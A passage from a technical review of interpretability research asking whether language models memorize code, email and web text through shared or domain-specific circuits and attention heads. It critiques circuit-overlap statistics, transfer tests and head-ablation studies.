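The puzzle is smaller than they make it. They say the memorized passages in Stoehr and colleagues' study resisted changes to the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, but fine-tuning only those weights did make the model forget the passages. Disrupting a recitation by changing one word of the prompt was harder. Overwriting activations is much more forceful than changing a word, so both studies can be right even if there is no separate trigger.

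### The comparisons that are missing

Lasy and colleagues searched for circuits only on Wikipedia. To show that email has its own mechanism, they would have had to find a circuit on email and show that it outperforms the Wikipedia circuit there. Testing circuits from all four domains on every domain would give 16 results instead of four. If the email circuit recovered 90% on email and 50% on Wikipedia, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger. If it recovered about 60% on both, the weak induction results would be due to the method.

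Even a full grid would need careful interpretation, because the prompt pairs change along with the domain. A fork in a biography may be between "who" and a full stop, while a fork in a source file may be between two variable names. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that different contrasts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. A Wikipedia circuit could therefore do worse on code only because the forks in code involve different kinds of token.

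There is also no test on text the model has not memorized. Running the 14-edge patch on ordinary Common Crawl sentences would show whether it ruins predictions in general. If it did not, the removal results would become real evidence of a shared memorization mechanism.

The evidence is also limited in scale. Lasy and colleagues lacked the computing power to run Memorization Decision outside Wikipedia, so the task meant to capture the start of memorization has no cross-domain results. All their results come from one model with 125 million weights and one training collection. They acknowledge most of these limits, and add that their circuits may be specific to Wikipedia or artefacts of how they built the prompt pairs.

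## When are two different circuits two different mechanisms?

Circuit searches return different edges even when a model does the same thing every time, so two circuits with different edges are evidence of two mechanisms only if they also perform different computations. If someone repeated Lasy and colleagues' search on code and email, the new circuits would almost certainly contain different edges, but that alone would not show that the mechanisms are domain-specific.

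### How one mechanism can produce several circuits

Redundancy is one reason a search can find different circuits in the same model. Suppose either of two attention heads can do a job alone, and the search removes components one at a time. If it starts with the first head, the model still works without it, so the search discards that head. The second head is now indispensable, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with the second head, the circuit would contain the first one instead.

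Sampling noise has a similar effect. A search scores each edge on a limited number of prompts, and a different set of prompts would give slightly different scores. The search keeps only the edges that score above a cut-off, so a small difference in score can determine whether an edge is included. With a cut-off of 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 on code and 0.099 on email belongs to the code circuit but not the email circuit, although it matters about equally for both.

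These effects can add up to a large difference. If a task depends on 60 edges that every search finds, plus any 40 of 200 roughly equivalent ones, two searches will both find the 60 and, by chance, about 8 of the same others. The two circuits then share 68 of the 132 edges that appear in either, a Jaccard overlap of only 0.52, even though there is one mechanism.

Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for cases where circuits for different conditions differ in structure but perform the same computation. They tested for it by changing the words in a task while keeping the task fixed.

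### A copying task with rare and common words

Each of their prompts consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. A shortened prompt might be "apple river stone lamp cloud paper apple river stone", where the right answer is "lamp". Because the words are unrelated, the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copy the word that came next.

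In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the Pile. Each band covers a factor of about 3.5 in frequency, so the four together span a factor of about 150. To keep other differences small, the researchers used 703 lowercase words per band and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands. The researchers used three separate datasets for each condition and found one circuit for each of five Pythia models on each dataset, or 75 circuits in total.

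Their search method, ACDC, tests the edges one by one. It replaces each edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and permanently drops the edge if the model's output barely changes. In the corrupted prompts, random words replace the repeated five words, so there is nothing to copy. In the models with 160 million or more weights, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The full 70-million-weight model was poor at the task, so its results are harder to interpret.

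| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.97 |

The overlap columns show that low overlap between two circuits is not enough to establish two mechanisms, because even circuits for the same frequency band overlap little. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words have an overlap of about 0.366, meaning they share just over a third of their combined edges. The baseline, two circuits for the same band, is only 0.385. The gap of 0.019 is statistically reliable, so word frequency does affect which edges the search picks, but most of the difference between the circuits has nothing to do with frequency.

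### Testing whether the circuits do different work

The last column of the table comes from a test of function. The researchers started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added a band's own edges and measured how much accuracy rose, both on that band and on the other conditions:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the band's own prompts)

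Transfer efficiency is the accuracy gain on other bands' prompts divided by the gain on the band's own prompts. A value of 1 means that the added edges help equally on all bands, while a value near 0 means that they help only on their own band, as one would expect if each band had its own mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band's prompts and by 0.733 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010.

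It isn't entirely clear which edges this measures. Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those found in only one condition, but they also report that such edges contribute almost nothing. The gain of 0.756 matches the full accuracy difference between the universal core and a band's full circuit, so they appear to have added everything outside the core, including edges that several conditions share. This doesn't overturn the result, since the full circuits were right 88% of the time on their own band and 86% on the others. But if they did add all those edges, the 0.97 measures how well whole circuits transfer and is little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

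The scores behind the average are also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the search kept more edges for rare words. That fits the data, though rare words may also need extra processing that common words don't. Either way, the circuits for rare words work well on common ones, which is hard to explain if the two rely on separate mechanisms.

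The universal core is not enough to do the task. In Pythia-1.4B, it reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But in every model with 160 million or more weights, the edges found in three or more of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuits. Redundancy would produce this result. If each search keeps a different one of several equivalent routes, the edges common to all searches may not include a complete route, even though the edges found in most searches do.

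Repeated searches on the same band support the same conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. Even so, across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on the other datasets from their band as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Makou and colleagues also tested the full models, without using circuits. In these interchange interventions, they ran a model on a prompt from one band and replaced its residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt from another band. If both bands represent the answer in the same way, the model should give the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

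This is weaker evidence than the transfer results. The researchers report the results for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream probably contains the answer. A swap there would work even if the model had found the answer in two different ways, so it shows a shared format for answers more than a shared way of finding them.

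A small advantage for a circuit's own band remained, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points depending on the model. It disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros rather than with activations from corrupted prompts, and they conclude that it was an artefact of the replacement method. But in the three largest models, replacing activations with zeros left the circuits with almost no accuracy, so this test could hardly have detected an advantage there, and a small real difference between the bands remains possible.

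The main pattern also appeared in a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a distracting noun in between. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the three bands with matched word lengths. The circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the imbalance in transfer was reversed in four of the five models.

### A control with two known mechanisms

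High transfer would mean little if the tests could never detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore built models with two mechanisms by training ten small four-layer transformers on prompts made of a cue, six random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. With the first cue, the right answer is the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. With the second, the model has to ignore the six tokens and look up the query in a fixed table, which it can learn only in training.

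For example, suppose the six tokens are "k f t b m r" and the query is "t". The copying rule gives "b". The table might give "w", which isn't in the prompt. So two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the two rules depended on different parts of the network. They replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in three of the four layers with averages. In one model, copying accuracy fell from 100% to zero, while table lookup still worked perfectly. Doing the same to the MLP layers cut table accuracy from 100% to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models showed this separation. In the seventh, table lookup also relied on attention, so the researchers excluded that model.

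They then ran the same search and the same transfer tests on the six models as on Pythia:

| | Word frequency (Pythia-1.4B) | Copying and table lookup (six small models) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.97 | −0.056 |

Here the circuits do different work. The edges specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other, which is why the transfer efficiency is negative. A value of −0.056 means that if the edges specific to copying raised copying accuracy by 40 points, they would lower table accuracy by about 2 points. Whole circuits scored 57.7% on the rule they did not come from, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

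The table also shows that an overlap means little on its own. The overlaps between different conditions, 0.366 and 0.211, are fairly close, and circuits as small as those in the control would overlap by 0.141 from their size alone. The experiments differ much more clearly in how far overlap drops when the condition changes, which is 0.019 for word frequency and 0.578 for the two rules.

The researchers set criteria in advance for detecting two mechanisms: transfer efficiency had to be below 0.5, circuits had to transfer well between datasets for the same rule, and overlap had to drop by at least 0.15 between rules. All six models met these criteria, so the high transfer between frequency bands was not simply due to tests that always give high transfer.

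It was an easy case, however, because one rule depended mainly on attention and the other on MLP layers, and the researchers excluded the one model in which the two shared more of the network. Two memorization mechanisms in a large model might share many heads and differ only in a few later steps, and the control doesn't show whether the tests would detect that difference.

### What carries over to memorized text

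Neither experiment tests memorization in the sense used here. In the copying task, the answer is in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored it. Table lookup requires stored content, but each answer is a single token from an artificial table, whereas reciting a licence or a biography requires producing a long sequence in the right order.

Word frequency is also a much narrower difference than domain. The frequency bands share a prompt layout and a rule, and the researchers removed as many other differences as they could. Code and email differ in vocabulary, punctuation, layout, sentence structure and amount of boilerplate. A model could use one copying mechanism for rare and common words and still retrieve code and email differently.

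The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether memorization has domain-specific mechanisms. But they show that low overlap between a code circuit and an email circuit would not be enough to establish that such mechanisms exist, and that transfer tests can distinguish at least some real differences from spurious ones.

### How much circuits change from sample to sample

Lasy and colleagues found their circuits with EAP-IG. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when the data change slightly. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, including choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

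Their main test was bootstrap resampling. From a dataset of prompts, they drew a new one of the same size at random, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561. Across models and tasks, overlap ranged from 0.33 for one Llama model to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement.

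Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did. Across the five combinations of model and task with results for both tests, the average overlap works out to 0.80 for rewording and 0.43 for resampling. This comparison leaves out verb agreement, which had no rewording test. An EAP-IG circuit for code and one for email could therefore differ considerably just because of which examples were sampled.

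Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by patching it on each prompt, and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Estimates from EAP, the simpler gradient method, varied even more relative to their average. The search then uses these noisy scores to choose which edges to include.

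Méloux and colleagues caution that measuring how much circuits vary does not show why they vary. Several different circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, in which case more data won't help. The variation may also come from a small sample or rough estimates, which better methods could fix.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better estimate does help. Because EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation, it gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the activation barely moves in most of them. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds up the results:

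CEAP score = Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (change in the activation during step k)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 10 in five steps, by 8 in the first and by 0.5 in each of the others. The output rises one for one with the activation until it reaches 8, then stays level, so the true effect is 8. The gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 0.2 by the total change of 10 and gets 2, while CEAP gets the correct value, 1 × 8 = 8.

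Wu and colleagues also proved that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong. In tests on four models and three tasks, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more. Using CEAP would reduce the noise in a comparison of domains, but it would not remove redundancy, because a search with perfect scores still has to choose between equivalent routes.

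### Circuits that follow the form of the prompt

Other studies found much larger differences than those between frequency bands. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from several sentence templates and used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

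Sampling noise can't easily explain this, because it should have reduced the overlap within the groups as well. Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, and that it may therefore be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task. They cite Méloux and colleagues as finding that rewording can change circuits dramatically, although the published overlap after rewording is fairly high. This may be because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues looked at one prompt at a time.

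Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied how models name the recipient in sentences that begin by mentioning two people. For example, after "Mary and John went out, and John gave the bottle to", the right answer is "Mary". They varied the wording of the prompts and the order of the first two names. Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompt. It works backwards from the components that directly affect the answer to find the signals that make each attention head attend to one word rather than another.

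The circuits formed families, but the families differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by the order of the names, and the wording made little difference, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by wording. Sorting the prompts only by name order would have revealed the main division in GPT-2 small but missed it in Pythia-160M. Source labels such as "GitHub" and "Enron email" could mislead researchers in the same way.

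Franco and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 small, an attention head that moves the right name to the end of the sentence is used for both name orders but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the measured difference between the signals does not depend on them.

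The amount of overlap between two circuits therefore doesn't prove whether they share a mechanism. For example, a circuit for memorized code and one for memorized email could use the same heads, with those heads responding to different features of the prompt in each case.

These findings can be reconciled with phantom specialization because the studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the solution to the copying task intact. Changing the order of two names, however, can break a shortcut such as "pick the second one", so the model would need another method. Domains differ in form as well as vocabulary, which makes them more like templates than frequency bands. But form also varies within a domain, as it does between a Wikipedia biography and a Wikipedia table.

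The evidence on templates is also less complete. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one family work on prompts from another. Wu and colleagues did not publish a full set of transfer results either, but they describe one case. They used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead. This suggests that the circuits really do function differently, but one case can't show how common such differences are.

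Whether two mechanisms count as different also depends on the level of detail. At a coarse level, GPT-2 small handles both name orders the same way, by finding the name that was not repeated and copying it. At a finer level, it uses different cues to find that name. Makou and colleagues looked only at which edges mattered, so their tests could have missed a finer difference like this. Anyone who claims that code and email have different memorization mechanisms should say at which level they differ.

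### Five ways in which two circuits can match

Researchers also face this problem when they compare different models, because head 2 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrowed from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical, and proposed five ways in which circuits can correspond. He had different models in mind, but most of his criteria can also apply to circuits for two kinds of text in one model:

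| Criterion | Two circuits match if they | Applied to memorized code and email |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the same job | Each circuit restores memorized text of the other kind |
| Developmental | Appear at a similar point in training | Both emerge at about the same time |
| Positional | Sit at a similar depth in the network | Both use early heads and late MLP layers, for example |
| Relational | Connect to other components in the same way | In both, the same sort of head feeds the same sort of layer |
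| Configurational | Occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations | Both represent the prompt in similar directions of the residual stream |

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, calls the functional criterion the most important and offers the list as a starting point that others may extend. Circuits with few edges in common met the functional criterion well in the copying experiment but failed it in the two-rule control.

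Trott also tested two of the criteria on a simple component, an attention head that looks at the immediately preceding token. He measured this behaviour in four sizes of Pythia, with nine versions of each trained from different random starting weights. The behaviour appeared at a similar point in every case, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but the heads' positions in the network varied more. The saved copies of Pythia make it practical to check the developmental criterion for memorization. But a similar timetable would be only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because unrelated abilities may also appear at the same time.

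### What a claim of domain-specific mechanisms must pass

Comparing circuits across domains first requires extracting them repeatedly within each domain. If circuits from two samples of memorized email overlap by 0.4, an overlap of 0.37 between email and code is little evidence that the mechanisms differ. If the overlap is 0.8 within email and 0.2 between email and code, there is a structural difference to explain. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The Pythia-1.4B circuits for copying had an overlap of only 0.385 between datasets and still worked about equally well, so an unstable circuit can be useful, but its list of edges is a poor basis for comparing mechanisms.

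Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, used repeated extraction to guarantee that decisions about a circuit's edges hold when the dataset changes slightly. Their method searches for a circuit on many random subsets of the prompts. It keeps the edges that nearly all runs include, rejects those that nearly all runs leave out and makes no decision about the rest. If each run drops each prompt with a probability of 90%, and a decision requires more than 95% of runs to give the same result, then by their formula each decision holds, with high statistical confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by at most five added, removed or replaced prompts. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

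Such a guarantee covers only small changes to the data and doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that could perform the task. Keeping only the most stable edges can also be risky when a model has several equivalent routes. If one route is found in half of the runs and another in the other half, neither appears often enough to be kept. The universal core in Pythia-1.4B, which kept only edges common to every condition, lost most of its accuracy for a similar reason.

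The second requirement is a full transfer matrix, like the 16-result grid described earlier but with several circuits per domain. If a mechanism is domain-specific, its circuits should have an advantage on their own domain that clearly exceeds the variation between repeated searches. Researchers should publish every cell, because an average can hide an imbalance like the one between rare and common words. They should also compare circuits of similar size, since larger ones may transfer better just because they contain more of the network.

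The scoring must also be strict. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this made the universal core in Pythia-1.4B 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected edges. It restores so much of the network that almost any circuit might seem to work in every domain. For memorization, the score should also measure whether the model predicts the memorized token again, not only whether some other token is no longer the top prediction.

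Even a strict matrix can't distinguish every possibility. In the earlier example of two domains that use the same two mechanisms in different proportions, a circuit scored 74% on its own domain and 26% on the other. If the circuits had no common core, this would give a transfer efficiency of 26/74, or 0.35. Two domains whose mechanisms partly overlap could produce the same figure. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to break the results down by type of passage.

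The third requirement is a control known to contain two mechanisms, preferably in the same model and with similar text. One option is to compare passages that a model recites from its weights with passages whose continuation it can copy from earlier in the prompt. Researchers would first need a separate intervention to confirm that the model handles the two cases differently, since it might use its stored knowledge in both. They could then mix the cases in known proportions to find the smallest difference that the search and transfer tests can detect. Without that figure, similar results for code and email could mean either that they share a mechanism or that the tests are too coarse to separate them.

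## Do code, email and web text rely on the same attention heads?

In the broadest comparison of domains so far, the attention heads that mattered most for memorized text differed greatly from one domain to another. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads of 18 models from six families and found only a few that mattered in nearly every domain. They took those few to be crucial for memorization itself and the rest to be specialized by domain.

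The experiment can't establish either conclusion, because it didn't include ordinary text from the same domains. A head that matters for memorized code may be one the model needs for any code.

### Removing one head at a time

Chen and colleagues drew 300,000 passages per domain from each model's training data and looked for those that the model could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They then removed one head at a time, replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and had the model write the continuation again. Every head requires a new run on every passage, so they limited the test to 10,000 memorized passages per domain in models of up to 7 billion weights, and 2,500 in larger ones.

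The published formula for a head's importance is

importance = (positions at which the new token equals the original token) / (length of the continuation)

The printed formula must be a slip, since it gives the highest score to a head whose removal changes nothing. Chen and colleagues write that a larger score means a more important head, and that a score of 0.15 means 15% of the tokens changed. The intended score is therefore 1 minus the printed one. If 24 of 32 tokens stay the same when a head is removed, its importance is 0.25, not 0.75. The results also make sense only on this reading. Heads in the first layer of OLMo1 score about 0.15 in the model with 1 billion weights and 0.05 in the one with 7 billion. Under the printed formula, removing a single head from the larger model would change 95% of the text.

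Even the corrected score is a rough measure. Each token the model generates depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything after it. A head that directly affects only the second token can therefore score far higher than one that directly affects only the thirtieth.

### How much the lists overlap

Chen and colleagues listed the top 20% of heads for each domain and compared the lists. Two such lists would have a Jaccard overlap of about 11% by chance, as in the earlier example of a model with 100 heads.

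| Model | Domains | Overlap between two domains | Overlap between two passages from one domain | Heads on every domain's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 17 | 46% | 58% | 1.56% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 15% | 68% | 0% |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | 6 | 18% | 84% | 0.44% |
| OLMo3-32B | 48 | 22% | 97% | 1.37% |
| StarCoder-7B | 21 | 14% | 97% | 0% |

In Pythia-12B, an overlap of 15% means that about 26% of the heads on one domain's list are also on another's, compared with 20% expected by chance. In OLMo3-32B, about 37% are shared. Two passages from the same domain share far more of their top heads, about 81% in Pythia-12B and 98% in OLMo3-32B.

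The lists of attention heads probably differ for reasons other than domain-specific mechanisms. StarCoder was trained only on code, so its 21 "domains" are programming languages and related file types. They include both JavaScript and TypeScript, which is JavaScript with some additions. In StarCoder-7B, no two domains' lists overlap by more than 19%. If low overlap meant separate mechanisms, the model would need different ones for these two nearly identical languages.

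### Passages compared with passages, domains with domains

One overlap column compares individual passages, while the other apparently compares lists that summarize whole domains. Averaging over many passages reduces the effect of each passage's quirks, so lists for whole domains should agree more closely than lists for single passages. In Pythia-1B, the most similar pair of domains has an overlap of 93%, well above the 58% for two passages from the same domain. The gap between 15% and 68% in Pythia-12B could therefore understate the difference between domains.

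Near-copies could also inflate the within-domain figures. Many memorized passages may be almost identical, such as the same licence notice in different source files. Two such passages would depend on the same heads even if other passages in the domain did not.

Tied scores could matter even more. A score based on 32 tokens can take only 33 values, so a model with 1,024 heads, such as Pythia-6.9B, must have many heads with equal scores. Suppose only 20 of them change a given passage when removed. The top 20% contains 205 heads, so 185 of those would have scored zero. If the software always orders tied heads the same way, two passages that depend on entirely different heads could still share 185 of their top 205, for an overlap of 82%. The problem would grow with model size, because a single head matters less in a larger network. Within-domain overlap does rise with size in most of the families.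 Chen and colleagues don't say how they ranked tied heads.

One could check this directly by comparing the attention heads listed for one memorized source file with those listed for one memorized email. If the two lists also overlapped by 80 or 90%, domain would not explain the high overlap within domains.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer design, though it studies neurons and tasks rather than attention heads and memorized passages. Its authors listed the top neurons for each task and calculated how much more the lists overlapped within a domain than between domains. They then shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times to see how often chance produced as large a difference. To test memorization this way, researchers could remove near-copies, split each domain's passages into batches, and compare the top attention heads for each batch.

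Comparing attention heads across domains also requires enough memorized passages from each domain. Chen and colleagues' count for Pythia-12B lists 8,380 memorized GitHub passages but only 27 Enron emails, and between one and six passages in each of seven other domains. It is unclear how these counts fit with the stated sample of 2,500 per domain. Chen and colleagues report, for example, that EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, shares unusually many heads with GitHub and with a set of mathematics exercises, and they suggest that the model memorizes all three by rigid rules rather than by meaning. But their count includes only two memorized passages from EuroParl and none from the mathematics exercises.

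### Heads that matter in every domain

More heads appear on every domain's list than chance can explain. If the lists were independent, a head would be on all D of them with probability 0.2^D. For OpenLLaMA's six domains that is 0.0064%, but in the 13-billion-weight model 0.44% of heads are on all six lists, about 70 times the expected share. For Pythia's 17 domains the probability is about one in 760 billion, and for OLMo3's 48 it is smaller still, so chance would be very unlikely to produce even one such head in either case. In OLMo3-32B, 1.37% of heads are on all 48 lists.

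Pythia-12B has no head that appears on every list, but this is weak evidence against a shared mechanism because the requirement is so strict. Suppose a head helps in every domain but, because of sampling noise, appears on each list only 90% of the time. It would have a 17% chance of appearing on all 17 lists, and a chance below 1% of appearing on all 48. It is more informative to count the heads that appear on more than half of the lists. In Pythia-12B, 3.75% of heads do, compared with roughly 0.3% if the lists were independent, so even this model has heads that matter across many domains.

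Chen and colleagues propose that these shared heads, which lie mostly in the early and middle layers, perform a general retrieval step, and that specialized heads in later layers then add the domain-specific content. Memorization would then be one mechanism in its first stage and several in its second. But an overlap above 0.2^D only rules out independent lists. Heads that the model needs to write any text would also appear on every list.

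### Memorization heads or heads for code?

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on text from the same domain that the model has not memorized. The importance score can be used on such text because it compares the model's new output with its own earlier output. Suppose that removing a head changes 30% of the tokens in memorized code. If removing it also changes 30% of the tokens in unmemorized code but only 5% in memorized email, the head is probably used for code in general. If removing it changes only 5% of the tokens in unmemorized code, the head may be specific to memorized code.

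Chen and colleagues removed heads only while the model was reciting memorized text. In a separate experiment, they compared memorized with unmemorized passages by adding random noise to the first layer's activations. Later layers corrected less of the noise when the passage was memorized. But memorized text contains a lot of code, and they don't report matching the two groups by domain, so the result could partly reflect differences between code and prose.

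A fair control would need ordinary text that comes from the same domain as the memorized text and is about as predictable, because models are much more certain of memorized text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found that the gap between the logits of Pythia-2.8B's two most likely tokens averaged 8.8 on memorized passages and 2.0 on others. Where the gap is small, removing almost any head can change the output. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison with similarly predictable text to future work, and they did not compare domains. Eichin and colleagues matched their memorized and unmemorized passages by number of copies, but their samples exclude code.

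The closest substitute is research on ordinary text in different languages, which shows the same pattern without any memorization. *Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much worse a model would predict Wikipedia articles without each head. For Llama-3.2-3B, it selected the top 19% of heads for each of ten languages, almost the same cut-off as Chen and colleagues used. About 5% of all heads were selected for every language. In Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, about 1% were selected for every language even with a cut-off of 4%.

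Liu and colleagues then disabled these shared heads while the models summarized news articles. The average quality score fell from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, and some summaries became repetitive or nonsensical. Disabling the same number of random heads made almost no difference. The heads that Chen and colleagues found in every domain could likewise be needed for all text, including memorized text.

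Liu and colleagues also found heads that mattered mainly for one language. Disabling the Chinese heads in Aya raised its perplexity on Chinese text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, from 8.7 to 14.1, while disabling random heads raised it only to 8.9. If Chinese and Spanish articles can depend on different heads without being memorized, code and email can too.

*RACE* (2026) compared the most important 1% of individual neurons for mathematics problems, programming tasks and Wikipedia text. In the attention layers, 26% of the neurons on at least one of the three lists were on all three, compared with only 8.5% in the MLP layers. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports a sharper division between English and code in three models, where the top 2% of neurons overlapped by at most 0.15%. This is below the 1% expected by chance, so the selection method may favour neurons that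 set one domain apart from the others. Neither paper studied whole attention heads or chose text because it was memorized, but both show that a network can use partly different components for code and prose.

Chen and colleagues also did not test what the heads do, for example by disabling the top heads for email and checking whether the model could still recite code. The different lists may therefore be another case of phantom specialization, with different heads performing the same function.

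### Memorized labels in earlier research

The suspicion that location depends on the kind of text rather than on memorization has a precedent in research on classification. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including the small GPT-Neo, on 12 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They had replaced 15% of the training labels with wrong ones, which the models could learn only by memorizing.

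They looked for the layers responsible with four methods:

- swapping layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels
- resetting layers and retraining them on correctly labelled examples
- measuring which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels
- testing at which layer the activations reveal that an example has a wrong label

The methods were tested on models in which only two known layers could have learned the task with wrong labels. Swapping and retraining found those layers almost every time, while the other two methods ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time.

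In the main experiment, changing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. Early layers mattered most overall, but the balance between early and later layers depended on the task, and the ranking of tasks was largely the same across the four models. Later layers mattered more for tasks on which the model generalized well to new examples. Where a label was memorized therefore depended partly on how the model handled the task in general, and the same may be true of memorized code and email.

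This is only an analogy, because a wrong label is a single category attached to an input, whereas a memorized passage is a long sequence that the model has to produce in order. Dankers and Titov caution that the two need not work the same way.

### Which domains supply the memorized text

Models also differ in what kinds of text they memorize, which affects any general claim about their attention heads. Chen and colleagues divided the domains into structured text (such as code and mathematics), free text, and an intermediate category for text with a conventional style (such as legal documents).

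| Family, from the smallest to the largest model listed | Structured share of memorized passages | Free-text share |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B to 12B | 75% to 74% | 6% to 9% |
| OpenLLaMA, 3B to 13B | 66% to 59% | 22% to 28% |
| OLMo1, 1B to 7B | 57% to 50% | 11% to 16% |
| OLMo3, 7B to 32B | 49% to 44% | 45% to 48% |
| OLMo2, 7B to 32B | 45% to 40% | 46% to 48% |

Free text makes up a larger share of memorized content in the largest model of every family. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models understand language better and can therefore memorize prose by its meaning, but they did not test this explanation.

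The differences between model families are harder to interpret because the categories are uneven. For Pythia, structured text includes Enron emails and parliamentary proceedings, while arXiv papers count as free text. OLMo2 has a large mixed domain that Chen and colleagues counted as free text. They also sampled the same number of passages from every domain, so the shares depend on how many domains each category contains. OpenLLaMA has two structured and two free-text domains, while OLMo3 has 15 structured and 24 free-text domains.

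Most of the text that Pythia memorizes is code. In the detailed count for the 12-billion-weight model, 79% of the memorized passages come from GitHub, which is more than the 74% that the category table gives for all structured text. A result about "memorized text in Pythia" that does not separate the domains is therefore mostly about code.

### Predicting what a model will memorize

Models memorize a larger share of the text in some domains than in others, but similar signs indicate which passages they will memorize. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) showed this in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* by fine-tuning three models on six kinds of text, with a million passages per run: web pages, code, mathematics, books, Enron emails and chatbot conversations. A passage counted as memorized if the fine-tuned model reproduced 50 tokens exactly after a 50-token prompt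 and the original model could not.

Before fine-tuning, they measured how compressible each passage was, how well the original model predicted it, and how much one training step on it would improve the prediction. They then trained a classifier to predict from such measurements which passages the model would memorize. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random memorized passage above a random unmemorized one (0.5 for guessing).

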